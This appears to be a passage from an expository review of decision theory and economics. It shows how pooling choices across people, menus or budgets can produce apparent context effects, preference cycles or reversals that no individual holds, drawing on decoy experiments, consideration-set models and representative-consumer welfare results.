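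Molter and colleagues provide better evidence about individuals, although their options were numerical. Forty people each made 225 choices among three gambles, one of which they played for money. The researchers adjusted the gambles to each person's tastes so that the two main options, the target and the competitor, were about equally attractive. If the decoy had no effect, the target would get half of the choices that went to either of these two. With a dominated decoy, it got 56%, with a plausible range of 51% to 60%. The compromise effect was weaker. The target got 53%, and the plausible range included 50%.

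People varied widely around those averages. Nine of the 40 chose the target in more than 70% of the attraction trials. For the overall average to be 56%, the other 31 must have averaged about 52% or less. A few people were highly sensitive to decoys, but most showed little or no effect.

### Distorted preferences or constructed ones

These effects could mean that a person has one preference between A and B, which some menus distort, or that the person has no settled preference until they have to choose. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, describes the second view, in which people often construct their preferences while answering the question.

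The first view suits the model in *Deviations of rational choice* (Kruis, Maris and colleagues, 2020). In this model, a person's evaluation of the options fluctuates, and context effects appear if they choose the first option that stands out alone. If they keep evaluating until the process settles, their choice probabilities satisfy IIA. Those settled probabilities would then be a natural candidate for the person's true preference. But Noguchi and Stewart cite studies in which time pressure weakened the context effects, so hasty choices are not necessarily the most distorted.

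Simonson's results fit the second view better. He argues that people who are unsure what they want look for the option with the best reasons behind it, and that being better than a decoy counts as a reason. When he told students that they might have to justify their choices to the class, the attraction effect grew by about 17 points. The compromise effect hardly changed, although he had expected it to grow too.

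Both views may be right about different choices. A decoy can't do much to sway someone who strongly prefers B, and Molter and colleagues deliberately chose gambles that people were nearly indifferent between. In Huber and colleagues' repeated test, 78% of choices were the same with and without the decoy, though some of that consistency may be due to memory. Not every response to the menu needs correcting, either. Huber and colleagues mention a diner who never orders the most expensive dish. Adding a more expensive dish makes the diner more likely to order the one that used to be the most expensive, which breaks regularity but follows a consistent rule.

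Context can change even a choice between two options, so the classical definition of preference does not avoid the problem by considering only such choices. In Simonson's battery experiment, an unavailable third option reversed the order of the two that people could choose. Earlier choices matter too. Simonson and Tversky had people choose between gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or CDs, where an extra coupon cost $10 in cash. Of the people who had just seen gifts where a coupon cost $5, 73% took the gift with more cash, compared with 47% of those who had seen a price of $15. If these people had a preference beforehand, at least one of the two figures misrepresents it. If they formed it while choosing, both figures can be accurate, and what most people prefer depends on what they have just seen.

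## Telling unstable choices apart from differences between people

Suppose people choose A more often than B from one menu, but B more often than A from another. Individuals may have changed how they compare A with B, or the other options on each menu may have drawn away different people, leaving a different group to choose between A and B. Pooled choices often look the same in both cases, and they can show a pattern that no individual follows.

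Suppose a theory predicts that people will take the riskier gamble in each of three problems. One third of people take it only in problems 1 and 2, one third only in problems 2 and 3, and one third only in problems 1 and 3. In each problem, two thirds of people take the riskier gamble, so the majority choices fit the theory perfectly even though no individual's choices do. Hertwig and Pleskac discuss this problem in research on prospect theory, a leading account of how people choose under risk, in *The Construct–Behavior Gap and the Description–Experience Gap*.

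Pooling can also hide changes in people's choices. In the second dinner crowd described earlier, everyone switched from chicken to steak or from steak to chicken when frogs' legs were added to the menu, but the shares of the two dishes stayed the same.

### Context effects without any unstable choices

Hutchinson, Kamakura and Lynch (2000) raised this problem for consumer experiments in *Unobserved Heterogeneity as an Alternative Explanation for "Reversal" Effects in Behavioral Research*. As Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022) summarise the argument in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, a population may contain classes of people who each care strongly about a particular attribute. Their combined choices can show a context effect even if nobody in any class shows one.

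Four cars illustrate this. Car A costs $25,000 and gets 35 miles per gallon, and car B costs $20,000 and gets 30. Car C is the most expensive and most efficient, at $30,000 and 40 miles per gallon, and car D is the cheapest and least efficient, at $15,000 and 25. Half of the buyers care mostly about fuel. They follow the Luce model with weights of 6 for C, 3 for A and 1 for B, and almost never choose D. The other half care mostly about price. They follow the same model with weights of 6 for D, 3 for B and 1 for A, and almost never choose C. All figures in the table are percentages.

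| Menu | Fuel buyers | Price buyers | All buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A 30, B 10, C 60 | A 25, B 75, C 0 | A 27.5, B 42.5, C 30 |
| A, B, D | A 75, B 25, D 0 | A 10, B 30, D 60 | A 42.5, B 27.5, D 30 |

B leads A by 15 points when the third car is C, and A leads B by 15 points when it is D. On both menus, fuel buyers choose A over B by three to one, and price buyers choose B over A by three to one. The overall lead changes because C draws away fuel buyers and D draws away price buyers, as in the earlier example of two groups that each satisfy IIA. This looks like a similarity effect in the combined shares because each new car hurts the one it most resembles.

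A researcher who has repeated choices from each buyer can detect this. A similarity effect should favour B on the menu with C, and A on the menu with D. Among a fuel buyer's choices of A or B, the favoured car gets 25% on the first menu and 75% on the second, which averages 50%. For a price buyer the figures are 75% and 25%, which also average 50%, so no buyer shows an effect. If the researcher pools the buyers before calculating the rates, the favoured car gets 61% on both menus.

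*The appropriacy of averaging in the study of context effects* (Liew, Howe and Little, 2016) provides evidence that such classes exist. One of its experiments repeated an earlier study of choices between consumer products, such as notebook computers that differed in weight and battery life, with 134 participants instead of the original 48. The researchers used a statistical method that sorts people into clusters and found distinct groups, although the average suggested one typical chooser.

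The later reanalysis by Katsimpokis and colleagues found differences between people that the average in these data hides. They estimated the average similarity effect at between 47.7% and 55.4%, where 50% means no effect, so the average alone could describe a group in which nobody responds to similar options. But the correlation between people's similarity and compromise effects was −0.77, which is too strong for independent noise to produce. The people most drawn to the middle option tended to show the weakest similarity effects, or reversed ones.

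### Adding up choices from two menus

Many recent experiments use two menus of three options, like the cars. In each menu, the context should favour one option, the target, over another, the competitor. These two options swap roles between menus, so a person's liking for one of them should cancel out. Whether it does depends on how the researcher combines the choices from the two menus.

Suppose someone chooses the target 30 times and the competitor 20 times on the first menu, then the target 10 times and the competitor 15 times on the second. The target's rates are 0.60 and 0.40, which average 0.50. (The paper misprints the second denominator as 10 + 5, but its answer of 0.50 is correct.) Because the two options swap roles between menus, the person chose the same option over the other by three to two both times, so IIA holds exactly and the context had no effect.

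Several studies instead added up the counts. The target then gets 40 of 75 choices, or 0.53, which looks like a small context effect. Because 50 of the 75 choices come from the first menu, adding the counts gives it twice the weight of the second.

The same mistake can produce a large false effect in one steady person. If a fuel buyer from the previous example faces each menu 100 times, they take the favoured car 10 times out of 40 on the menu with C and 75 times out of 100 on the menu with D. The pooled rate is 85 out of 140, or 61%. The first menu contributes only 40 choices to that rate because the buyer took C the other 60 times.

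This should matter little for the attraction effect, because hardly anyone chooses a decoy that is plainly worse than the target. It should matter more for similarity and compromise effects, where the third option may be many people's favourite. In simulations, Katsimpokis and colleagues found that pooled counts could produce false effects or hide real ones, depending on which menu had more recorded choices.

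They then reanalysed five studies, each of which had tested all three effects on the same people. Three involved consumer products: the 2014 study by Berkowitsch, Scheibehenne and Rieskamp, its repeat by Liew, Howe and Little, and a 2019 study by Cataldo and Cohen. In the other two, by Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote, people picked the likely murderer from three suspects (2014) or the largest of three rectangles (2015).

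With the menus weighted equally, the attraction effect still appeared in the same four studies, and Cataldo and Cohen's was still the only exception. The table shows the results that changed. Each range is a 95% interval for the target's rate, and a range that includes 50% is consistent with no effect.

| Study and effect | Pooled counts | Equal weight for each menu |
|---|---|---|
| Cataldo and Cohen, similarity | 52.6–55.3% | 46.6–51.4% |
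| Cataldo and Cohen, compromise | 47.8–49.8% | 48.0–52.5% |
| Trueblood and colleagues 2014, similarity | 51.2–58.0% | 47.5–56.2% |
| Trueblood and colleagues 2014, compromise | 50.5–58.3% | 49.7–59.5% |
| Liew and colleagues, compromise | 45.7–55.6% | 50.1–57.9% |

Some of these changes are slight. Both compromise effects in the last two rows end up within half a point of the dividing line, and other tests put them on the other side. The similarity effect in the murder study is more clearly lost. When Katsimpokis and colleagues kept that study's original type of test and changed only the weighting, the p-value rose from 0.012 to 0.43.

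Seven of the 15 possible effects (three in each of five studies) remained under equal weighting, and four of those seven were attraction effects. Compromise and similarity effects therefore look much less dependable than attraction effects, at least as averages over people.

### Regularity as a test

Pooled shares can violate IIA even when every person satisfies it, so such a violation is weak evidence about individuals. A violation of regularity is much stronger evidence that some individuals violate it too, because averaging preserves regularity.

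Si's two-person example is no exception, because each person already violated regularity. Both satisfied simple scalability, but that condition doesn't rule out such violations because it allows a different formula for each menu size.

The obvious test of regularity compares choices from a pair with choices from the same pair plus a decoy. Katsimpokis and colleagues show that two menus of three can also test it, even if nobody ever chose from the pair. Suppose both menus contain A and B, plus a decoy that favours one of them, called the target. The target is A on the first menu and B on the second. Under regularity, A's share on the first menu can't exceed its share from the pair, and B's share on the second can't exceed its share from the pair. Since the shares from the pair add up to 100%, the target's two shares can't add up to more than 100%, or average more than 50%. These are shares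 of all choices, including choices of the decoy.

This test is harder to pass than the usual comparison of target and competitor, because choices of the decoy count against the target. Katsimpokis and colleagues applied it to four studies, and three still showed an attraction effect. In the study by Berkowitsch and colleagues, the target's average share was between 57.8% and 64.0%. In the rectangle study, the range was 48.2% to 52.6%, so the evidence for a violation disappeared. A reported "repulsion effect", in which a decoy had seemed to make people avoid the target, also disappeared.

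We can also work out how many people must violate regularity. If the target's average share is 60%, its two shares add up to 120%. They add up to at most 100% for someone who satisfies regularity and at most 200% for anyone else, so at least 20% of people must violate it. Even 57.8%, the bottom of the range for Berkowitsch and colleagues, requires about 16% of people to do so, and no amount of variation in taste can explain that result.

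Passing the test is much less informative. If a decoy makes some people more likely to choose A and others less likely, the average can stay the same or fall. A decoy that is chosen a few times can also pull the target's share below 50% while still influencing people.

### Hard comparisons or different tastes

Regularity can't be tested when every menu has two options, because the test requires menus of different sizes. But shares from pairs can also look unstable. In John Clithero's snack experiment, KitKat beat fruit snacks by a smaller margin than would be possible if one scale described everybody's preferences.

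The two explanations have different implications for a shop. If KitKat and fruit snacks are hard to compare, many people who buy fruit snacks may be making a mistake, but if tastes differ, those people are buying what they want.

Si gives a test of whether different tastes alone could explain a population's choice shares. Si adds the share of people who choose A over B, the share who choose B over C, and the share who choose C over A. Anyone with a fixed ranking makes one or two of these three choices, because making all three or none would mean their preferences were circular. The total for a population of such people must therefore be between 1 and 2. Si proves that the same limits hold if people choose with noise, as long as each person's choices satisfy simple scalability.

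For KitKat, M&M's and fruit snacks, in that order, the total is 0.84 + 0.58 + 0.39 = 1.81, so differences in taste are enough to explain the shares. If the shares were 90% for A over B, 90% for B over C and 60% for A over C, the total would be 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2. No mixture of tastes could produce those shares, but a person who found A and C unusually hard to compare could.

Hard comparisons can't explain some other cases. In the same experiment, M&M's beat fruit snacks, fruit snacks beat Reese's and Reese's beat M&M's, each with 58% of choices. Someone who merely finds a comparison hard still chooses the better option more than half the time, so no such person could produce a cycle alone. The three shares add up to 1.74, which a mixture of tastes can produce in the same way as Condorcet's cycle.

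Si applied the test, and a more general version for larger groups of options, to two datasets. In Clithero's experiment, 31 people chose once from each of the 136 possible pairs of 17 snacks. The other dataset, from a 2018 study by Ekta Prashnani and colleagues, has 192,000 judgements about which of two distorted pictures looks more like the original. The table shows how often the pooled shares contradict each explanation.

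| Options compared | One scale for everyone | One ranking for everyone, some pairs harder | Different tastes, one scale per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three snacks | 41.8% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Five snacks | 99.0% | 26.4% | 0% |
| Three pictures | 29.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Five pictures | 92.6% | 7.3% | 0.7% |

The explanation that people have different tastes fits the data better than the explanation that some pairs are harder, even though it allows fewer patterns of shares. If the shares for five options were random numbers, the first explanation would fit 4.8% of the time and the second 11.7%. Most of the few failures among the pictures could also be due to chance. When Si found failures in half of the responses and retested them on the other half, only one of 22,400 sets of three pictures and 66 of 174,720 sets of five clearly failed.

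This shows that the shares can be explained without assuming that some comparisons were harder than others. It doesn't prove that all were equally hard, or show how much each person wavers. For up to six options, Si proves that shares on pairs alone can't distinguish people with different tastes who choose noisily from people with fixed rankings. To find out whether individuals' choices are stable, a researcher has to ask the same people again.

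Clithero did ask them again, in a separate task where the same 31 people compared each snack with a 3 Musketeers bar ten times. For both fruit snacks and M&M's, 26 of them gave the same answer all ten times. Nine always preferred fruit snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, while six always had the opposite preferences. Remembering earlier answers may have made people more consistent, but it would not explain why these two groups had opposite preferences. Their answers are direct evidence of stable differences in taste for these snacks.

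### Cycles within one person

The same reasoning applies to a single person who faces each pair many times. They may choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each more than half of the time, without ever holding cyclic preferences, because they may have different transitive rankings on different occasions. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober made this argument in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) and tested whether a mixture of transitive rankings could explain the choices. They reanalysed earlier experiments that had seemed to refute transitivity and found little evidence against it.

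Michael Birnbaum objected that they tested only the proportion of choices for each pair and assumed that a person's choices were independent of one another. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on half of all days, and the reverse on the other half. They choose each option in a pair 50% of the time, so the three proportions add up to 1.5. That is between 1 and 2, so this person passes the test even though their preferences are never transitive.

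Birnbaum instead looks at combinations of answers. He assumes that people's preferences stay fixed within a session but that they make occasional errors, so asking every question twice in that session helps to separate preferences from errors. Someone who answers three pairs at random will produce a cycle one time in four, but will produce the same cycle in both rounds only one time in 32. A person who keeps repeating the same cycle is therefore unlikely to be making random errors. The approach depends on the assumption of fixed preferences, but it can detect the person who alternates between two cycles.

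Allowing for differences between people doesn't always weaken an earlier finding. Hertwig and Pleskac comment on a reanalysis by Regenwetter and Robinson of experiments in which people either read the odds of a gamble or learned them by sampling outcomes. Earlier researchers had concluded, partly from pooled choices, that people give rare outcomes too much weight when they read the odds and too little when they learn from experience. Regenwetter and Robinson considered all 4,096 possible combinations of preferences over six described and six sampled problems, and let people differ and waver. In one study the data still favoured the original conclusion by about 300 to 1 over a model with no restrictions.

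Hertwig and Pleskac welcome this result but point out that people in these experiments differ in what they have seen as well as in what they want. Someone who samples a gamble five times has a 59% chance of never seeing a prize that has a 10% chance of coming up on each draw. They may then ignore the prize, which looks like underweighting a rare outcome, even if they correctly weight everything they saw. Two people with identical tastes can therefore choose differently because they drew different samples. A model that lets preferences vary will treat this as a difference in taste unless it also includes each person's experience.

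### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

Choice-pricing reversals raise the same difficulty. Researchers usually compare the share of people who choose the safer gamble with the share who price it higher, and treat a gap between the two as evidence that preferences are unstable. O'Donoghue and colleagues (August 2026) work out how large the gap must be before noise and differences between people can no longer explain it.

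Unequal noise in the two tasks can make choices and prices disagree. But if the noise is symmetric, a person with a stable preference for the safer gamble still favours it at least half the time in both tasks.

If people's tastes and noise can vary in any way, as long as each person's noise is symmetric, the two shares can differ by as much as 50 points. Nearly all of the earlier experiments on these reversals fall within that limit, so their shares can't establish that preferences were unstable. Stronger assumptions narrow the range, but even the strongest set that O'Donoghue and colleagues consider allows half of all possible combinations of shares. In their collection, 45% of the 323 older experiments and 23% of the 424 newer ones fell outside this narrower range, but chance could explain about half of these cases.

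Linking each person's choice to their own price makes the test much stronger. Someone who values a gamble far above a sure payment should usually choose the gamble, but pooled shares don't show whether they do. As reported earlier, O'Donoghue and colleagues used linked data to reject stable preferences in most groups.

The direction of the instability depended on the gambles. When people compared a sure amount with a gamble that had two possible outcomes, they were more cautious in choices than in prices. When the gamble had three outcomes, they were more cautious in prices. When they compared two gambles, there was no consistent difference. However, the test assumes normal distributions, so a rejection could also mean that this assumption is wrong.

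### A population in which nobody has a ranking

Caliari and Petri call a person irrational if no ranking explains their choices, which happens when someone takes an option from a large menu but rejects it after some of the other options are removed. They prove under what conditions pooled shares could come from a population made up entirely of irrational people, like the diners who all switched.

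For example, each of the 100 members of the 40/35/25 population has a fixed ranking, but the following 100 people produce the same shares on every menu.

| People | From A, B, C | From A, B | From A, C | From B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | A | B |
| 25 | B | A | C | C |
| 10 | B | A | C | B |
| 20 | C | B | C | B |
| 5 | C | A | C | B |

Everyone in this table chooses an option from the full menu that they reject in at least one pair. For example, the 40 people who choose A from all three options choose B when C is absent. A still gets 40 choices against B, because 40 other people switch to A.

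With three options, there is an easy way to check whether an entirely irrational population could have produced the shares. The check adds up each option's shares on the three menus that contain it. A person who takes A from all three of those menus must have a ranking with A on top. An irrational person can therefore take A from at most two of them, so the total for an irrational population can't exceed 200%. Caliari and Petri prove the converse, that if no option's total exceeds 200%, an entirely irrational population could have produced the shares. In the 40/35/25 population, the totals are 120% for A, 170% for B and 110% for C.

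If an option's total exceeds 200%, the excess is the smallest share of people who can have a ranking with that option on top. In the dinner example with a 51 to 49 split, chicken's total was 51 + 51 + 100 = 202%, so the minimum was 2%.

A rational population can pass for an irrational one if and only if its members' rankings are different enough. This is always possible when no ranking belongs to more than a quarter of the population. With three options, it is impossible when more than two thirds of people share a ranking. In between, it depends on how closely the rankings agree. If a population has only two rankings, one the reverse of the other, any split that gives each ranking at least a third of the population works. If the two rankings differ only in the order of their top two options, as with chicken and steak, the split has to be exactly even.

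The theorem shows that an irrational population could produce the same shares, but not that such a population is likely. The people in the table have to make opposite switches in exactly the right numbers, whereas the original 100 need only follow their rankings. But an analyst who prefers the simpler explanation is assuming something about individuals that can't be confirmed from the shares. Asking the same people to choose from both {A, B, C} and {A, B} would settle this case, because all 40 people who take A from the full menu would take B from the pair in the irrational population, and none would in the original one.

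## How data can reverse a preference that everyone shares

If everyone faces the same menu and each person chooses B more often than A from it, B gets the larger choice share. Write bᵢ and aᵢ for the probabilities that person i chooses B and A. Then

B's share − A's share = the average over people of (bᵢ − aᵢ),

and an average of positive numbers is positive. People may differ in how strongly they prefer B, how noisily they choose and what they think of the other options. The data can even include more choices from some people than from others, because a weighted average of positive numbers is also positive. In a small sample, though, A could still lead by luck.

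The result requires everyone to have the same menu. It also requires people who prefer B to choose it more often than A, which they may not do if they haven't noticed B. It applies only to options that people choose between, so it doesn't cover the preferences an analyst infers by fitting an imaginary consumer to a population's total purchases.

Every choice must also have the same chance of being recorded. If everyone chooses B 60% of the time, but a website logs every choice of A and only half the choices of B, its records will show 40 choices of A for every 30 of B.

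### Unequal menus

Suppose everyone ranks B first, A second and C third. One shop has no B in stock, so its 70 customers choose between A and C, and all take A. Another shop stocks all three options, and its 30 customers all take B. The pooled data show 70 choices of A and 30 of B, although nobody would take A if B were available.

Dividing choices by offers gives the correct order here. The shops offered A to 100 people, of whom 70 took it, and B to 30 people, who all took it.

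This correction works whenever everyone has the same fixed ranking and each option is in or out of stock independently of the others. People then choose an option whenever it is in stock and nothing they like better is. If they prefer B to A, every option that would keep them from choosing B would also keep them from choosing A, and so would B itself. B therefore has the higher rate, however rarely shops stock it.

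The correction can fail if B tends to be offered with strong alternatives. In one example, everyone follows the Luce model with weights of 16 for a new option D, 8 for B, 4 for A and 1 for C. Each customer sees two options. Discount shops mostly offer A with C, and expensive shops mostly offer B with D.

| | Against C | Against D | All offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 of 90 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |
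| B | 8 of 9 (89%) | 30 of 90 (33%) | 38 of 99 (38%) |

B does better than A against both rivals but much worse overall. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The first example isn't quite an instance, because the first shop didn't offer B and so had no comparison to reverse. Dividing the number of times each option was chosen by the number of times it was offered doesn't remove the reversal, since the shops offered A and B about equally often. The pooled counts in some context-effect studies were misleading because of a similar imbalance.

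Giving the two rivals equal weight restores the order, with 61% for B and 50% for A. Fitting the Luce model also restores it, because the model accounts for which rival each option faced. Against C, the odds are 8 to 1 for B and 4 to 1 for A. But fitting the model only works reliably if the Luce model is correct, and reward models of the same family can reverse even a unanimous ranking, as the next section explains. If A had faced only C, and B had faced only D, the data would not have determined the order of A and B without further assumptions.

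### Options that people don't notice

People offered the same menu may not consider the same options. Suppose everyone prefers B to A, but each person notices A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.3, independently, and takes the best option they notice. The 30% who notice B choose it. Another 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% notice A but not B, so they choose A. The other 14% notice neither and choose nothing.

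Let γ(A) and γ(B) be the probabilities of noticing each option. A leads when

γ(A) × (1 − γ(B)) > γ(B), or equivalently γ(B) < γ(A) / (1 + γ(A)).

If 80% of people notice A (γ(A) = 0.8), A leads when fewer than about 44% notice B. If everyone notices A, the threshold is 50%. Only people who overlook B choose A, so B can't fall behind once at least half of people notice it. This holds even if noticing one option affects the chance of noticing the other.

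Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, develop this idea into a model of one person's choices. The person has a single ranking, and each option has a fixed probability of attracting their attention, which doesn't depend on the menu. They take the best option they notice, or a default such as leaving the shop if they notice nothing. The choice probability of an option x is therefore

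P(x | M) = γ(x) × the product of (1 − γ(y)) over every y in M that ranks above x.

If everyone has the same ranking and the same attention probabilities, the formula also gives the population's choice shares.

A third option can change the order of the shares in this model too. Suppose everyone ranks C between B and A and notices it with probability 0.5. When a shop adds C, B keeps its 30%, but A falls to 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 28%. B is now ahead of A, although C leads both with 35%. The working paper, Manzini and Mariotti (2012), gives the general condition for such reversals. They can happen because adding an option reduces the shares only of options ranked below it.

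Since the shares can have the wrong order, Manzini and Mariotti infer preferences from how the shares change when an option is removed. If a shop that stocks only A and B drops B, A rises from 56% to 80%. If it drops A instead, B stays at 30%. Because only A's share rises when the other option is removed, people rank B above A. Under the Luce model, both shares would have risen.

The fraction of people who choose nothing reveals how much attention each option gets. In the example, this fraction is 14% with A and B on the menu, 10% with A and C, and 35% with B and C. The formula for A is

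γ(A) = 1 − √(0.14 × 0.10 / 0.35) = 0.8.

The product of the first two fractions has two factors equal to the chance of missing A, and one factor each for the chances of missing B and C. Dividing by the third fraction removes the factors for B and C. Manzini and Mariotti prove that, with data from enough menus, only one ranking and one set of attention probabilities fit the model.

That proof assumes a single ranking, which a population may not have. The model is a special case of random utility, so the same shares could also come from people who notice every option but have different tastes. Someone who overlooks B makes the same choices as someone who would rather have nothing than B. If the shares come from people overlooking options, some of the 56% who chose A would have been happier with B, but if they come from different tastes, everyone who chose A got what they wanted.

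The assumption of fixed attention is also debatable. Manzini and Mariotti support it by citing a study of product brands in which noticing one brand appeared to be independent of noticing another. Dean (2022), in the lecture slides *Bounded Rationality I*, finds it strange that the rest of the menu should have no effect on whether an option is noticed.

The slides describe a weaker assumption, from Cattaneo and colleagues, that adding an option never makes people more likely to consider any particular set of the existing ones. Under this assumption, an analyst can conclude that people prefer A to B if removing B makes them less likely to choose A. Such a drop would violate regularity, and the example has no such violation, so the analyst can't use the weaker assumption to infer a preference between A and B there. With no restriction on attention, any ranking fits any data, because people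 might notice only the option they choose.

### When every option gets equal attention

In the two-option example, A can lead only because people notice it more often than B. Dardanoni, Manzini and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring Cognitive Heterogeneity from Aggregate Choices*, study a population in which everyone has the same ranking but some people consider more options than others. Someone who considers two options out of ten is equally likely to consider any two. They prove that if some people consider exactly two options, the order of the choice shares matches the order of preference. This is because people choose the best option they consider, and a higher-ranked option is the best in more of the possible sets.

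The shares from a single menu are then also enough to work out how many options people consider. Suppose three options get 65%, 25% and 10%, and everyone chooses something. Only people who consider just one option can choose the worst one, and a third of them do, so 30% of people must consider one option. These people also account for 10 percentage points of the middle option's share. Its other 15 points come from people who consider two options, a third of whom choose it, so 45% of people consider two. The remaining 25% consider all three.

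This calculation assumes that everyone has the same ranking. That may be reasonable when people choose between shops selling the same product or banks offering the same kind of deposit, where they mostly compare prices or interest rates. If tastes differ in an unknown way, choices from one menu aren't enough to show how many options people consider. With two options, a 60–40 split could mean that everyone considers both and 60% prefer the first, or that everyone prefers the first but only 20% consider both, while the other 80% consider one at random. Dardanoni and colleagues show that following the same people's choices on three occasions is generally enough to recover how many options they consider, provided that number stays stable over time.

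### List positions and defaults

People who read a list from the top are unlikely to give every option equal attention. The economist Herbert Simon suggested that people look at options one at a time and take the first that is good enough. Dean shows that this is sensible if each look takes a fixed amount of effort and people know the range of quality to expect.

Suppose an option's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and looking at another option reduces a person's payoff by 0.02. Someone who has found an option worth u can expect to gain (1 − u)²/2 by looking at one more, so they should stop when u reaches 0.8. If A is worth 0.85 and B is worth 0.95, everyone takes whichever they see first. A website that lists A first will therefore record only choices of A, although everyone would choose B if they saw both. If the site randomises the order, each option gets half of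 the choices, so the data still don't show that everyone prefers B.

A list's order can affect what people choose even if it is only weakly related to quality. Dean points out that if the order is even slightly related to what people like, they should start at the top. In a long list, the last option may be almost as good as the first and still never be chosen. The slides refer to a study by Daniel Feenberg and colleagues of how this kind of order bias affects which economics working papers people read and cite.

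Defaults can have a similar effect. Dean describes a model by Abaluck and Adams-Prassi in which everyone sees the default, but only a fraction μ look at the alternative. If everyone prefers the alternative, it gets μ of the choices and the default gets 1 − μ, so the default is chosen more often when μ is less than one half.

Price changes can reveal this. Under the model's assumptions about utility, if everyone looked at both products, a $1 increase in either product's price would add the same amount to the other's share. Suppose the alternative has 20% of choices and gains 3 points when the default's price rises by $1, but the default gains only 1 point when the alternative's price rises by $1. The extra 2 points come from people who started looking at the alternative because the default became more expensive. Since 2 points are a tenth of the alternative's share, attention to it rises by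 about 10% for each dollar added to the default's price.

Dean summarises a 2012 study of online book sales by De los Santos and colleagues, based on the browsing records of 152,000 users. Shoppers typically didn't visit all the available stores, and in 37% of observations they didn't buy from the cheapest one. The book is the same everywhere, so anyone who cared only about price would have preferred the cheapest store. But some shoppers may have chosen a store for other reasons, such as faster delivery or greater trust.

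A laboratory experiment in the same slides leaves less doubt about what people wanted. Participants chose, with no time limit, from a list of sums written in words, such as "four plus eight minus four", and each option was worth the value of its sum. The table shows how often they failed to choose the most valuable option, based on 657 choices by 22 people.

| Options on the menu | Sums with 3 operations | Sums with 7 operations |
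|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 24% |
| 20 | 22% | 56% |
| 40 | 29% | 65% |

The average loss rose from $0.41 with ten simple sums to $7.12 with forty complicated ones. So making more options available led people to choose worse sums, although presumably everyone preferred more money. These failure rates don't establish a reversal, because the mistakes may be spread over many inferior sums. Even with forty complicated sums, people chose the best one 35% of the time, so a reversal would require them to choose a single worse sum more often than that.

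### The representative consumer

Economists often treat a whole population's purchases as the choices of one imaginary person, the representative consumer, who has the population's total income. They then use this consumer's preferences to judge whether a policy makes people better off. *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman, 1992) explains that the representative consumer can prefer one situation to another even when every real person has the opposite preference.

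Kirman shows this with a diagram of two people and two goods. A numerical version works even if the people are identical. Each person's utility is the quantity of good 1 multiplied by the quantity of good 2, so each person spends half of their income on each good.

- In the first situation, both goods cost $1 and each person has $10. Each buys 5 units of both goods, for a utility of 25.
- In the second, good 1 costs $4, good 2 costs $1 and each person has $24. Each buys 3 units of good 1 and 12 of good 2, for a utility of 36.

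Both people prefer the second situation. Together they buy 10 units of each good in the first situation, and 6 units of good 1 and 24 of good 2 in the second. An imaginary consumer whose utility from quantities x and y is the smaller of x + y + 29 and 4x + y would buy the same totals. With $20 at the first prices, x + y can't exceed 20, so utility is at most 49, which the consumer reaches by buying 10 units of each good. With $48 at the second prices, 4x + y can't exceed 48, so utility is at most 48, which the consumer reaches by buying 6 units of good 1 and 24 of good 2. This consumer therefore prefers the first situation, since 49 is more than 48.

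This doesn't contradict the result about a shared menu, because the two people couldn't have afforded either total in the other situation. The second total would have cost $30 at the first prices, when they had only $20, and the first would have cost $50 at the second prices, when they had $48. The purchases therefore don't show which total a single consumer would prefer, and that ranking comes from the analyst's formula.

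If the second total had cost less than $20 at the first prices, at least one person could have afforded their part of it, so they must have preferred what they bought. So when the representative chooses one total over a cheaper one, at least one person also prefers their part of the chosen total. Jerison (1997) proves this in general in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*.

Jerison also objects that Kirman's representative matches total purchases only at the two budgets being compared. The same is true of the imaginary consumer above, and data from a few more budgets would reveal the mismatch. In Jerison's own examples, the representative matches total purchases at every combination of prices and total income, yet disagrees with everyone.

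In one of these examples, two people have equal incomes and the two goods start at the same price. Initially, the first person spends about 81% of their income on good 1, and the second always buys three units of good 1 with each unit of good 2. If the price of good 1 doubles, each person needs 75% more income to be as well off as before. Jerison then changes their tastes so that they buy much less of good 1 whenever they are worse off than at the start. When they are at least as well off as at the start, they buy the same as before, so both still need 75% more income.

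To find out how much more income the representative needs, Jerison raises the price in tiny steps. After each step, total income has to rise by the price increase multiplied by the total quantity of good 1 purchased. The two people need different amounts along the way, although their needs match at the end. Soon the shared increase is too small for the first person, who falls below their starting utility and buys much less of good 1. That makes the next increase smaller, so the second person falls below their starting utility too. When the price has doubled, the representative has needed only about 12% more income. If everyone's income rises by 40%, both people are worse off than at the start, but the representative is better off.

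### When the representative agrees with the population

Economists know several conditions that rule out this kind of disagreement. The simplest is that everyone has the same preferences and income, provided the representative matches total purchases at every budget. Another, which allows tastes to differ, is that each person has a fixed share of total income and each person's spending proportions stay the same at every income level. Jerison's example starts with two people like this, and the disagreement appears only after their tastes change so that their spending proportions depend on how well off they are.

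A third condition is that, whatever the prices, income is distributed to maximise some measure of social welfare. Jerison (2023), in *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*, shows that a representative consumer can exist even when income isn't distributed this way. Dow and Werlang (1986), in *The consistency of welfare judgements with a representative consumer*, prove that a representative can become better off when every real consumer becomes worse off. They also show how to construct a measure of social welfare that gives the same rankings as the representative in any economy where this never happens.

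Even when disagreement is possible, it is often small. Jerison's 1997 paper finds that it can't be large for typical price changes if people have fixed shares of total income and buy more of every good as they get richer. The example with the 12% and 75% figures violates the second condition, because both people buy less of good 2 as they get richer. If the representative always spends half of its income on each good, doubling one price produces a discrepancy of at most about 6% in the income needed. Many macroeconomic models also use a representative who spends in the same proportions at every income level. In Jerison's examples based on such models, the discrepancy was less than 3.4%.

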